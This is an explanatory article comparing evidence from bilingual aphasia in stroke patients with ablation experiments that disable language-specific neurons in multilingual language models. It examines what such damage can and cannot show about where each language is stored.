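# Bilingual aphasia and the localization of languages in neural networks

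## Aphasia, ablation and the inference from damage to storage

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Some patients who speak two or more languages lose much of one and keep most of another. Neurologists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether such cases show that each language has its own place in the brain. Researchers who study language models, the neural networks that produce text in chatbots, have recently begun a similar argument. They can disable parts of a network and measure what it still does well. If disabling one part ruins the network's French but barely affects its English, the question is whether that part stores its French.

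Lesion-deficit inference means reasoning from what fails after damage to what the damaged part does. The scientific study of aphasia began with this method. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca linked loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe, where a region still bears his name. But his inference got the boundaries wrong. Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik (2026), in *Broca’s biases in modern aphasiology*, point out that the lesions of his two landmark patients extended beyond that region, and that later patients have had Broca's aphasia with the region intact.

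### Aphasia in people with more than one language

Aphasia can disturb speaking, understanding, reading and writing, and it may affect one of these much more than the others. Russell-Meill, Marte and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia*, estimate that it affects about a third of stroke survivors. Over half of the world's people speak more than one language, so many patients are bilingual. This literature uses "bilingual" broadly, not only for people equally fluent in two languages since childhood. Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues (2019), in *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?*, count anyone who regularly uses more than one language, and such people differ widely in when they learned each language, how well they know it and how often they use it. By convention, L1 is a person's first language and L2 is one learned later.

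Clinicians call an impairment parallel when all of a patient's languages suffer to a similar degree, and differential when one suffers more than another. Both are judged relative to how well the patient knew each language before the aphasia. A woman who spoke halting German before her stroke and still does afterwards has lost little, even if she does badly on a German test. In selective impairment, the patient loses one language or never regains it, while another survives or recovers. Parallel impairment is the most common pattern, but a substantial minority of patients depart from it. In *Neurolinguistics and the Non-monolingual Brain*, Lorch (2009) observes that this is surprising if the brain processes all of a speaker's languages in the same way.

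Jean-Martin Charcot described one such patient in his 1883 lectures on aphasia at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. Lorch and Barrière (2003) retell the case in *The History of Written Language Disorders*. The patient, a 52-year-old Russian soldier, had spoken fluent French and German before his illness. Afterwards he could speak only Russian, though he still understood the other two languages well. His French came back over time, but his German, which he had learned last and knew least, stayed impaired. He could read all three languages but could not write in any of them.

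Charcot used the soldier to illustrate a rule that his friend Théodule Ribot, a founder of French psychology, had published two years earlier in *Diseases of Memory*. Ribot held that newer memories are lost before older ones. The version for languages, now known as Ribot's rule, is that the earliest language survives best. His evidence was thin. Lorch (2009), in *Multiple languages, memory, and regression*, traces most of it to early nineteenth-century anecdotes about forgotten languages that returned in illness. In another of his cases, an old forester had spoken only Polish as a boy and then lived among Germans for thirty or forty years without, his children said, uttering a Polish word. Under anaesthesia he spoke, prayed and sang for nearly two hours, only in Polish. Ribot himself complained that authors reported such cases as curiosities and left out the details needed to interpret them.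 Lorch also searched that literature for a patient whose languages had failed in parallel and found none, although many patients and doctors of the time were multilingual, so it seems that doctors wrote down the striking cases.

Ribot thought that as the forester's newer memories failed, they stopped masking the older ones. He did not suppose that the forester had an untouched Polish region, either.

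Albert Pitres, a neurologist in Bordeaux who had trained under Charcot, cited the same soldier in an 1895 paper on aphasia in polyglots but proposed a different rule. He held that the language most familiar to the patient, "usually, but not always, the mother tongue", returns first because it rests on the most firmly fixed associations. Later writers turned his rule about the order of return into one about survival, and it is now usually stated as the most used language surviving best. The soldier's case cannot distinguish between the two rules, since German was both his latest language and his weakest. A patient who knew a later language better than the first could, but the published record contains few such patients. When Kuzmina and colleagues pooled results from 119 cases, L1 was better preserved overall, though not among people who had learned L2 before the age of seven. According to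 Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik, only four people in the sample had known their L2 better than their L1, and those four did better in L2.

Neither rule assigns a language to a particular place in the brain. Some patients never recovered one of their languages, and Paradis recounts in *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain* that this led some authors to speculate further that each language occupied a different part of the cortex. Pitres replied that a missing language may be inhibited rather than destroyed. He thought the lesion had left the language areas in a kind of inertia from which they could emerge, and that recovery was possible only because the tissue had survived. He still accepted that functions have places in the cortex, and regarded as proof a wine merchant he had described earlier, who could read, spell and write with his left hand but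 could write with his right only by copying. But he denied that a patient who cannot produce a language must have lost the memory of it.

Paradis strengthens the reply with a pattern that doctors first reported long after 1895. Some patients can speak French but not Arabic one day, and the reverse the next day. Destroyed tissue does not grow back overnight, so the stroke cannot have destroyed the Arabic that was missing on the first day. Paradis concludes that different cortical sites cannot explain such a case, but the alternation shows only that the tissue for both languages survived. That tissue could lie in one place or two.

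The idea of separate centres persists. *Selective deficit of second language*, a 2009 report on one Arabic-Hebrew speaker, MH, concludes that the two languages have distinct cortical centres and that the centre for Hebrew, the second language, is more fragile. By contrast, Green and Abutalebi (2008) argue in *Understanding the link between bilingual aphasia and language control* that one network represents both languages, and that selective recovery reflects damage to language control, the processes that select one language and suppress the other.

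### What there is to remove in a language model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so later layers work with what earlier layers have added. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

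Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the present one. A head might carry the gender of a French noun forward to the adjective that has to agree with it. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then works on each token's list separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every text. Some models have many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Despite the name, designers don't usually assign an expert a subject or a language, so researchers have to measure what each one ends up doing. All of these parts, from a single weight to a whole layer, are components, meaning that a researcher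 can disable them and leave the rest running.

Developers train the network on a mix of text in many languages, and the standard design reserves no component for French. Each training step adjusts a common set of weights, whether the passage is in French or Hindi. Much of the sharing between French and English is almost automatic, since they have an alphabet, many word fragments and most of their subject matter in common. Some parts of the network may also specialize, because French has endings and agreements that English lacks. Researchers call a neuron language-specific when a stated method links it more to one language than to others, but this measurement does not establish what the neuron does.

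### Ablation and perplexity

Ablation means disabling chosen components to see what changes. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour under study. Ablation is far more precise than a stroke, which destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. A researcher can disable one neuron, test the model, restore the neuron and try the next. But later layers still receive a number in place of the disabled component's output, and the researcher has to choose that number.

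Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes all three as total ablation, in contrast to adding random noise, which removes only some of the component's information about the current sentence.

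The choice of replacement value affects the result of an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero, even though zeroing looks like the natural equivalent of a brain lesion. If a neuron's output is normally around 5, an output of 0 is unusual and may act on later components as a strong signal. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), the mean is a better stand-in for missing information because it is the most general estimate of an unseen value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can push relevant ones in later layers into states outside their normal range. Its experiments looked for a small set of components that could do a task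 alone, and zeroing the rest meant keeping a larger set to preserve performance.

In a multilingual model, replacing a component's activation during a French sentence with its mean over English text removes the component's contribution, but may also push the model towards English because the mean resembles an English activation. A mean over both languages avoids this push but may not match either language.

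A common measure of the harm is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Higher is worse.

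Perplexity increases are hard to compare across languages. Suppose ablation raises a model's perplexity from 5 to 15 in English and from 20 to 40 in French. The absolute increase is larger in French (20 points against 10), but the relative increase is larger in English, where perplexity triples rather than doubles. Perplexity is also based on an average over tokens, so if the tokenizer splits French words into more pieces than English words, the two averages are taken over different kinds of units.

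### Four claims about a component

Suppose, again with invented figures, that ablating a few hundred neurons triples a model's perplexity on French and barely changes it on English, however one calculates the change. At least four things might be true of those neurons, and people easily confuse them.

Some units in a neural network may be more active on French text than on other text. Researchers can detect this by recording activations without damaging the network, much as brain scanning records activity in people. Higher activity does not show that the network needs those units to process French. Green and Abutalebi accept that neuroimaging identifies regions that support a task in bilinguals, but argue that it cannot establish which of those regions the task requires.

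Some neurons may be needed for French, in the sense that French gets worse without them. Ablation tests this claim, and a stroke tests it more crudely. Surgeons can also test it before an operation by applying a current to a spot on the cortex while the patient names objects. If naming fails in one language, they take the spot to be necessary for producing that language. Green and Abutalebi object that the failure does not show which part of producing a word the current has disrupted. A neuron's activity also does not establish how much a language needs it. A highly active neuron is dispensable if others can perform its function, and a neuron that is equally active in both languages may matter more to French if other neurons can replace it only for English.

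These components may be sufficient to evoke French, so that forcing them on makes the model write French where it would have written English. That would not show that they contain the language, because typing "answer in French" has the same effect, and those three English words contain no French grammar and hardly any French vocabulary.

The neurons may instead store the knowledge of French words, their forms and the ways they combine. This storage claim is stronger than the claim that the neurons are needed for using French. Charcot's soldier could still understand French, so he had lost something he needed for speaking it but not his knowledge of the language.

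### The premises of the inference

An ablation result is direct evidence about whether a network needs the ablated part to process a language. Inferring that the language is stored there, and mapping where the language is and is not located, requires five premises.

1. *The loss is larger for one language on a measure fair to all.* With patients the trouble is the missing baseline. A test after a stroke mixes what the damage took with what the person never knew, and doctors rarely have records from before, so they fall back on questionnaires. Russell-Meill and colleagues describe a comparison of seven such questionnaires in which one person ranked among the most bilingual on two of them and among the least bilingual on two others. A model can take the same test before and after ablation, which removes that difficulty and leaves the choice of scale.

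2. *A larger loss means the component does work that only this language needs.* Neuropsychologists call an unequal loss a dissociation, and a double dissociation when a second case or lesion shows the reverse. The rival explanation is that both languages use the component and one of them is less able to do without it. Kuzmina and colleagues mention a hypothesis of this kind for people: a language learned later and more deliberately may draw more heavily on general mental resources, and so suffer more when those run short, without having separate neurons. A model that has read far less French than English might be fragile in a comparable way.

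3. *That work is holding knowledge, and not selecting or reaching it.* This is where Pitres objected. Imagine a model that, after ablation, answers every French question correctly but in English. Its score for writing French would be close to nil, yet it plainly still understands French.

4. *The failure arises in the removed component and not in parts its removal disturbs.* A stroke can impair regions far from the dead tissue, an effect that neurologists call diaschisis. In a transformer the residual stream gives every ablation a route to the layers above, and a zero can do harm there that has nothing to do with what the component knew.

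5. *Conversely, a component whose removal does no harm holds nothing of the language.* Anyone who wants to say that French is here and nowhere else needs this premise as well, because the "nowhere else" rests on all the ablations that changed nothing. Duplicates would break it. Let two groups of neurons each hold the same French verb endings. Ablate either group and the model conjugates as before; ablate both and it cannot. Tested one at a time, each group would go down on the map as empty.

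## How two languages are lost and recovered after brain damage

In 1977, Michel Paradis, a neurolinguist at McGill University in Montreal, proposed the first structured classification of how bilingual people lose and recover their languages after brain damage. *Acquired Language Disorders in Bilinguals*, by Cargnelutti, Tomasino and Fabbro, lists six patterns in it, including parallel, differential and selective impairment. In a fourth, the blended pattern, patients cannot help mixing their languages. In the successive pattern, one language starts to return only after another has recovered as much as it will. In the antagonistic pattern, one language gets worse as the other gets better.

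In a parallel impairment, a patient loses about as much of one language as of the other, but the errors in each may differ. Nilipour, Rezai and colleagues (2012), in *Neuropsychological Double Dissociation between Linguistic Levels*, report that the Persian and English of a Persian clerk known as PA suffered about equally after a stroke. She spoke slowly and little, and in both languages she made grammatical errors when she repeated sentences or read them aloud. In English she only left out grammatical words and endings, whereas in Persian she also replaced some of them and rebuilt verb endings. Nilipour and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the two languages.

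*Paradoxical recovery* is an old name for cases in which the language that seemed less likely to survive is the one that does. *Paradoxical recovery in a bilingual patient with aphasia after right capsuloputaminal infarction* (2007) describes a woman whose mother tongue was Galician and who used Spanish less. After a stroke deep in the right side of her brain, her speech was fluent in Spanish but not in Galician. She understood both languages, but she had trouble repeating Galician and automatically translated it into Spanish. Sixteen months later her speech had not changed. Her impairment was differential, and neither Ribot's rule nor Pitres's predicts it, because Galician was both her first language and the one she used more.

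Selective impairment of one language can puzzle emergency doctors. Gray, Ernst and colleagues (2021), in *Stroke or No Stroke*, describe a man who arrived unable to express himself in English but still fluent in French. He understood English, and his score on the usual stroke severity scale was technically zero. His doctors considered giving him a clot-dissolving drug but withheld it when he began to repeat some English.

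Even this patient had lost only the ability to speak English, and the distinction between selective and differential impairment is often unclear. MH, the Arabic-Hebrew speaker in *Selective deficit of second language*, had aphasic symptoms in both languages, but they were worse in Hebrew. By Paradis's definitions that is a differential impairment, although the paper's title uses the word "selective".

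Dr. T, the patient in *Executive and Language Control in the Multilingual Brain*, was a 77-year-old retired radiologist. She had spoken Cantonese from birth, started English at 13 and learned Mandarin in her early twenties. After a head injury, she spoke fluently but switched between her languages and mixed them to a pathological degree. Clinicians use "mixing" to mean inserting words from one language into another, and "switching" to mean changing from one language to the other. Neither is a symptom in itself, and Russell-Meill and colleagues warn that some patients mixed or switched languages before their stroke, while others do so to work around a word they cannot find.

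A businessman known as AS showed both of the remaining recovery patterns. Nilipour and colleagues report that he was equally fluent in Persian, German and English before a brain injury. For a month afterwards, his Persian and German alternated, much as French and Arabic had in the patients Paradis cited as evidence against separate cortical sites. His English returned only once he could voluntarily control the other two languages.

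A clinician who examined AS only once that month might have recorded a selective loss of German or of Persian, depending on the day. Successive and antagonistic recovery unfold over time, so only repeated testing can reveal them. The other four patterns can be diagnosed in one session, so case counts depend partly on how often doctors retested their patients.

### Counting the patterns

Paradis later reviewed 132 cases published between 1990 and 1999. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, he found parallel impairment in 81 patients (61%), differential in 24 (18%), blended in 12 (9%), selective in 9 (7%) and successive in 6 (5%). In a later summary, Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik name selective and successive recovery as the other frequent patterns after parallel recovery, but these were the two rarest in the 1990s cases.

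The 61% is a weak estimate of how common parallel impairment is among bilinguals in general. Kuzmina and colleagues point out that 99 of the 132 patients (75%) came from two group studies, one of 50 speakers of Catalan and Spanish and the other of 49 speakers of Galician and Spanish. Nearly all had learned both languages early and knew them about equally well, and the languages in each pair are closely related. If early learning makes parallel impairment more likely, these patients raised the figure. The review included tumour patients as well as stroke patients, did not systematically specify which tests the patients had taken, and set no explicit criterion for calling two impairments similar.

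At least 18 of the 99 patients in the two group studies must have had a pattern other than parallel loss, because the review includes 51 such patients and only 33 of its patients came from elsewhere.

A second bias works in the opposite direction. According to Cargnelutti and colleagues, Paradis believed that parallel impairment is under-represented in the literature because doctors find it less interesting to report. Lorch found no parallel impairment in the nineteenth-century cases, which is consistent with under-reporting. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 61%.

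An older review gives less support to the idea that early learners differ from later ones. In *The Bilingual Brain* (1978), Albert and Obler reviewed 108 cases and found parallel and unequal impairments in similar proportions among early bilinguals and later learners. Neither Ribot's rule nor Pitres's fitted the cases on its own. Kuzmina and colleagues add that the patient's age, education and age of learning all influenced the outcome in that review.

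Franco Fabbro avoided the problem of selective reporting by testing a group of patients himself. All 20 spoke Friulian and Italian, had learned their second language between the ages of five and seven, and had used both regularly until their stroke. He gave them the Bilingual Aphasia Test, which Paradis and a colleague had designed to compare a patient's languages. The test now exists in more than 70 languages, with items matched for difficulty and cultural fit instead of simply translated. By Fabbro's count, 13 patients (65%) had similar impairments in both languages, 4 (20%) did significantly worse in their second, and 3 (15%) in their first.

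Kuzmina and colleagues object that Fabbro ran a separate significance test for each patient. At the usual 5% threshold, a test declares a difference one time in 20 when none exists. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. One of the three patients with the weaker first language did not reach the threshold anyway, with a p-value of 0.07. This is a good reason to doubt the label on any one patient. It does not explain away the whole result, since the chance of six or more false alarms in 20 such tests is only about one in 3,000.

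A test of one person can also easily miss a small difference, so a nonsignificant result does not show that two languages are equally impaired. Some of Fabbro's 13 patients may have had such a difference. He also did not measure how well his patients had known each language before the stroke. Kuzmina and colleagues think he assumed equal proficiency.

### First and second languages in 119 patients

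Kuzmina and colleagues used test scores instead of labels. They searched for studies published in English between 2000 and 2018, and included only patients who had regularly used more than one language before developing aphasia from a single stroke. This excluded aphasia caused by tumours, head injuries or dementia. Each study had to test at least two languages directly and report both the number of items the patient got right and the total number tested. For patients who spoke three or more languages, the researchers compared the first language with the other language the patient had used most.

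This left 130 patients from 65 studies. Six had learned both languages from birth, so neither language could be classed as their L1. Another five had taken too few test items for a reliable comparison. The main analysis covers the other 119.

For each patient the researchers calculated a ratio:

(L1 items correct ÷ L1 items tested) ÷ (L2 items correct ÷ L2 items tested)

Statisticians call this a risk ratio, although the "risk" here is that of answering correctly. A ratio of 1 means equal scores. Someone who gets 66% right in L1 and 60% in L2 has a ratio of 1.10, and so does someone who gets 22% and 20%, so the same 10% advantage can mean a difference of six percentage points or two. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the ratios because, on that scale, scoring twice as high in L1 is as far from equality as scoring twice as high in L2.

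Overall, patients did 10% better in their first language (L1). The advantage was 6% for understanding speech and 10% for producing it. The table gives the overall scores Kuzmina and colleagues found for different groups of patients.

| Patients | Number | L1 score relative to L2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 119 | 1.10 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Learned L2 before age 7 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.07 |
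| Learned L2 at 7 or later | 75 | 1.16 | 1.10 to 1.23 |
| Used L1 more | 27 | 1.19 | 1.09 to 1.30 |
| Used both equally | 52 | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.16 |
| Used L2 more | 24 | 0.95 | 0.87 to 1.04 |
| Knew L1 better | 27 | 1.16 | 1.06 to 1.26 |
| Knew both equally well | 63 | 1.06 | 1.01 to 1.12 |
| Knew L2 better | 4 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| Languages from different families | 29 | 1.12 | 1.03 to 1.23 |
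| Languages from the same family | 90 | 1.09 | 1.03 to 1.15 |

Patients varied widely around the averages. The usual statistic for disagreement among results was 1,025, compared with about 118 expected by chance if every patient had the same underlying ratio. One patient scored 73% lower in L1 than in L2 on one of the measures.

The L1 advantage does not seem to come from doctors publishing striking cases. Half of the patients came from studies that were not about differences between languages, and the researchers could not detect any difference between these studies and the rest.

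The clearest contrast is between early learners, who had no average gap between their languages, and later learners, who had a 16% advantage in L1. Kuzmina and colleagues chose seven as the dividing age partly by looking at a plot of these same results, and choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate a contrast. They also note that children in the sample started school in L2 at about seven. The effect does not depend on the cut-off, since the L1 advantage also grew with age of learning when they treated age as continuous. But within the later group, exact age mattered only for speech production.

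Some early learners' languages were unequally impaired, but the differences offset each other in the average of 1.00. The 13 who had used L2 more than L1 scored on average 14% lower in L1 than in L2, while those with other patterns of language use tended to score slightly higher in L1.

In the sample as a whole, patients who had mostly used L1 had a 19% advantage in it, while those who had mostly used L2 had no significant advantage in either language. This partly supports Pitres. Among late learners, the same trend appeared but was not significant, and even the 11 who had used L2 more did no better in L2 than in L1.

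The effect of proficiency was less consistent. People who were more proficient in L1 before the stroke had a larger L1 advantage in speaking (23%, against 3% for people equally proficient in both), but the difference in overall scores was not significant. The four people who were more proficient in L2 had all learned it early, so the results don't cover late learners who come to know L2 better than L1. Use and proficiency also overlapped, and Kuzmina and colleagues analysed them one at a time, so the two effects cannot simply be added together.

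Linguistic similarity had no detectable effect, whether the researchers compared language pairs from the same family with pairs from different families or used a finer scale on which German and Spanish counted as close and Spanish and Catalan as very close. But family relationship is a crude measure, and more specific similarities do matter in some tasks. In an earlier study that Kuzmina and colleagues cite, 15 French-English speakers with aphasia named pictures more accurately when the words in the two languages were alike. Fabbro's patients often left out pronouns in Friulian where its grammar requires them, an omission that Italian often allows. Similarity between languages may affect which mistakes patients make but not which language is more impaired.

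### The unknown baseline

None of the 65 studies had a formal test of the patients' languages from before the stroke. The researchers estimated this earlier ability, called premorbid proficiency, from what patients remembered and, in a few cases, from what relatives remembered.

Without an earlier test, the ratio that Kuzmina and colleagues calculated is hard to interpret, because it is really the product of two others:

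L1/L2 after the stroke = (L1/L2 before the stroke) × (share of L1 kept ÷ share of L2 kept)

Only the last factor describes the stroke's effect. Before the stroke, a hypothetical late learner might have scored 95% in L1 and 82% in L2 on such a test, a ratio of 1.16. If the stroke leaves 60% of each score, the patient now scores 57% and about 49%, and the ratio is still 1.16. This ratio matches the average for late learners, even though the impairment is parallel.

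Kuzmina and colleagues leave open how much of the late learners' gap existed before the stroke. Their best evidence that some of it is new comes from the 33 late learners classed as equally proficient in both languages before the stroke, who did 9% better in L1 afterwards. If the classification is right, the stroke widened the gap. But the classification has only three levels (better in L1, equal, better in L2), and "equal" could easily include people with a difference of a few per cent.

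Age of learning may also look more important than it is. Russell-Meill and colleagues observe that people who learn a language before seven often grew up surrounded by it, whereas many later learners immigrated as adults, so the groups differ in much besides age. They add that people can usually say when they started school or moved to another country, but must judge subjectively how well they spoke a language or how often they used it. A predictor that people recall accurately will tend to outperform one they recall vaguely, even if the second is the real cause. In Kuzmina's sample, the late learners were also nine years older on average when tested. Older patients had a larger L1 advantage in the whole sample, though not within either the early or the late group.

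Self-reported estimates of language history are still useful. In one study described by Russell-Meill and colleagues, a composite of these estimates accounted for 33% of the variation in patients' word and meaning scores in their first language and 38% in their second. In another study they cite, only some of the four Spanish-English speakers performed as their language history would suggest.

### Similar errors in unequal amounts

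In *Evidence for an integrated bilingual language system from discourse tasks in aphasia*, Chen, Marte and colleagues (2026) examined patients' errors, because comparing scores cannot show whether two languages break down in the same way. The 13 patients spoke Spanish and English and lived in the United States. In separate sessions for each language, the patients retold Cinderella, described pictures, talked about their stroke and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

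The researchers classified every error by linguistic level (sounds, word forms, sentence structure or meaning) and by the class of word involved, such as noun or preposition. They divided the error counts by the number of words spoken because some patients said much more than others. They determined which language had been dominant before the stroke by combining the answers to a long questionnaire on language history. By this measure, seven patients were Spanish-dominant and six were English-dominant.

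Patients made more errors in the weaker language. How dominant one language was before the stroke correlated strongly (0.83) with the difference between the two languages' scores on a standard aphasia test afterwards. But the types of errors were similar in both languages. Problems with word forms and sentence structure were more common than problems with sounds or meaning, and most errors were in nouns and verbs.

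To check this, Chen and colleagues drew up 26 error profiles, one for each patient in each language, and trained a classifier to tell whether a profile came from a dominant or a weaker language. It was right on 42% of the profiles it had not seen before, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A program that sorted the profiles into two groups without labels did no better at separating dominant from weaker languages. The researchers conclude that the two languages share one integrated system, and that dominance affects how available each language is.

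Their patients also switched from the weaker language into the stronger one more often than the reverse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to words being more available in the stronger language rather than to a failure to suppress that language.

The similarity is evidence against the simple view that the two languages are unrelated systems, but it has limits. With only 26 profiles, the classifier could miss a modest difference. The analysis also compares dominant languages as a group with weaker ones, so opposite patterns in individual patients would tend to cancel out, as when one patient has special trouble with verbs in the dominant language and another has it in the weaker one. The researchers also put errors specific to Spanish, such as wrong grammatical gender, into broad categories that English shares. That made the comparison possible, but the same method would have hidden some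 of the contrast between PA's Persian and her English.

The selection of patients matters more, because all 13 had mild or moderate aphasia in both languages and produced over 300 words in each. The man with fluent French and no English could not have taken part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that excluding people who said little probably also excluded those with more severe aphasia or a large disparity between languages. The sample can therefore show that parallel error profiles are common among milder cases, but not how rare selective loss is.

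Even within this sample, the gaps between languages were wide. On the 100-point aphasia test, one patient scored 23.7 points higher in Spanish and another 29.1 points higher in English. The average difference was only 2.5 points because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Some of each gap presumably existed before the stroke. The study had no healthy comparison group, and Chen and colleagues argue that healthy bilinguals would make hardly any meaningful errors in such simple tasks. They may be right, but people who can tell Cinderella without mistakes can still differ greatly in how well they know the language.

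### What a theory has to explain

Any account of how the brain holds two languages has to explain why parallel loss is the common outcome. A shared system would easily explain it, but separate systems can too if they lie close enough together for an ordinary stroke to damage both. Cargnelutti and colleagues describe a large study in which surgeons applied current to the cortex during operations. Most patients had some sites where the current affected both languages and others where it affected only one, while only two patients had shared sites alone. Russell-Meill and colleagues instead interpret the stimulation evidence as showing that the same sites typically serve both languages. On either interpretation, parallel loss after a large stroke doesn't establish whether the languages use the same tissue.

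The account also has to allow for rare cases of selective loss. Some patients with epilepsy temporarily lose one language after a seizure. Cargnelutti and colleagues suggest that abnormal electrical activity inhibits the circuits for that language without destroying them, and damage to language control might produce a longer-lasting loss of the same kind.

Finally, language history predicts some of the difference between a patient's languages after brain damage, but much remains unexplained. Cargnelutti and colleagues describe a woman who had learned her L2 at school, studied it at university and taught it for 18 years. It survived her brain damage better than her first language did, which fits Pitres's rule. Another woman lost her first language, an Italian dialect, and began to speak standard Italian, which she had learned at school and rarely used. Her case resembles that of the Galician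 speaker, and both women had damage deep in the brain, in or near the basal ganglia. Cargnelutti and colleagues link this region to the automatic processes that support languages learned in early childhood. They also describe a woman whose native language suffered after a stroke in one of these deep structures, and whose late-learned L2 suffered after a later lesion in the cortex, but they note that other patients have shown the opposite trend.

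## Experiments that remove language-specific parts of language models

In most ablation experiments on a model's languages, researchers search the network for components linked to one language, disable them, and measure the damage in that language and in others. The results depend on the search method because the ablation tests only the components that the search selected.

### Finding neurons by when they fire

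Many current searches build on language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a method from *Language-Specific Neurons* by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024). The researchers drew an analogy with Broca's area and supposed that some regions of a model contain universal knowledge, while others handle the vocabulary, grammar and idioms of a particular language.

To find the language-specific regions, they ran Wikipedia text through several models in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens for each, and recorded every neuron in the feed-forward layers. A neuron counts as firing on a token if its activation is above zero. The score for each neuron takes three steps:

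1. For each language k, find pₖ, the share of tokens on which the neuron fires.
2. Divide each share by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to 1: p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ.
3. Calculate the entropy of these normalized shares: LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ.

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing spreads across languages. It is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln n, for one that fires equally often in all n languages. Here are four invented neurons for three languages, where the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10.

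| Neuron | Fires on English tokens | Fires on French tokens | Fires on Chinese tokens | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 5% | 0.51 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 60% | 0.83 |
| D | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.51 |

Neuron A's normalized shares are about 0.07, 0.86 and 0.07, and its low entropy marks it as a French neuron. Neuron D has the same entropy although it hardly ever fires, because normalization discards the overall rate. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. To exclude neurons like D, they linked a neuron to a language only if its firing rate in that language exceeded the 95th percentile of all the rates they measured. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, that threshold was 51.5%.

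Neuron C is harder to classify. In a comparison of seven languages, a neuron that fires in only two of them can score about 0.69 out of a possible 1.95, which may be low enough for LAPE to select it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE then treats the neuron as specific to both languages. This happened often in the largest LLaMA-2 model, where Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons. Their counts for the individual languages add up to about 34,500, so each neuron was assigned to 1.5 languages on average.

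Researchers also have to choose the cut-offs. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the share of neurons it keeps from 1% to 5%. Some neurons will always rank in the lowest 1%, so the evidence that a model has specialized neurons has to come from the ablation.

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, and perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had removed. They also had GPT-4 grade the largest model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, whereas removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effects were less specific among related languages. The score for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, and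 to 2.57 without the Spanish ones.

These results support the claims that the neurons are more active in a particular language and that the model needs them to use it. Tang and colleagues also raised the neurons' activations to their usual level for a language, and the model then answered in that language more often, which is some evidence that the neurons are sufficient to evoke it. But they draw the stronger conclusion that a model's proficiency in a language is "predominantly due to a small subset of neurons", and they describe language-specific regions as the ones that handle vocabulary and grammar. This comes close to claiming that the language is stored there, which none of these measurements tests.

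In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to the same sentences in different scripts. It identified almost entirely different sets of neurons for Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters. For most languages not normally written in the Latin alphabet, fewer than 30% of the neurons found in either script were found in both. Scrambling the word order made much less difference. In languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the original and scrambled versions often exceeded 70%. A neuron that encodes Hindi grammar should respond to Hindi in either script and be sensitive to word order, so many of the neurons that LAPE links to Hindi may be responding to its script instead.

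### Estimating what each component contributes

Because a neuron can be active without being necessary, researchers rank neurons by how much damage disabling each one would do. They usually estimate this damage from the intact network, since disabling every neuron in turn is slow. Even the smallest LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, and each would need a separate test in every language.

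One common estimate uses gradients. The gradient of a weight describes how much the model's prediction error L changes when the weight w changes very slightly. If the error kept changing at the same rate all the way down to w = 0, removing the weight would change it by

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

A single backward pass gives the gradients of all the weights, so using them to estimate the effect of removing each weight takes little compute. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and setting a large weight to zero is a large change. It also treats each weight separately, so it can miss two weights that can each compensate for the loss of the other. Researchers still have to ablate the components they select to check the estimate.

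*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses a different estimate, relevance propagation. This method starts from the score that the model gives its prediction and divides that score backwards among the neurons that contributed to it, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. Le and Li argue that this is better evidence of a neuron's function than its firing rate.

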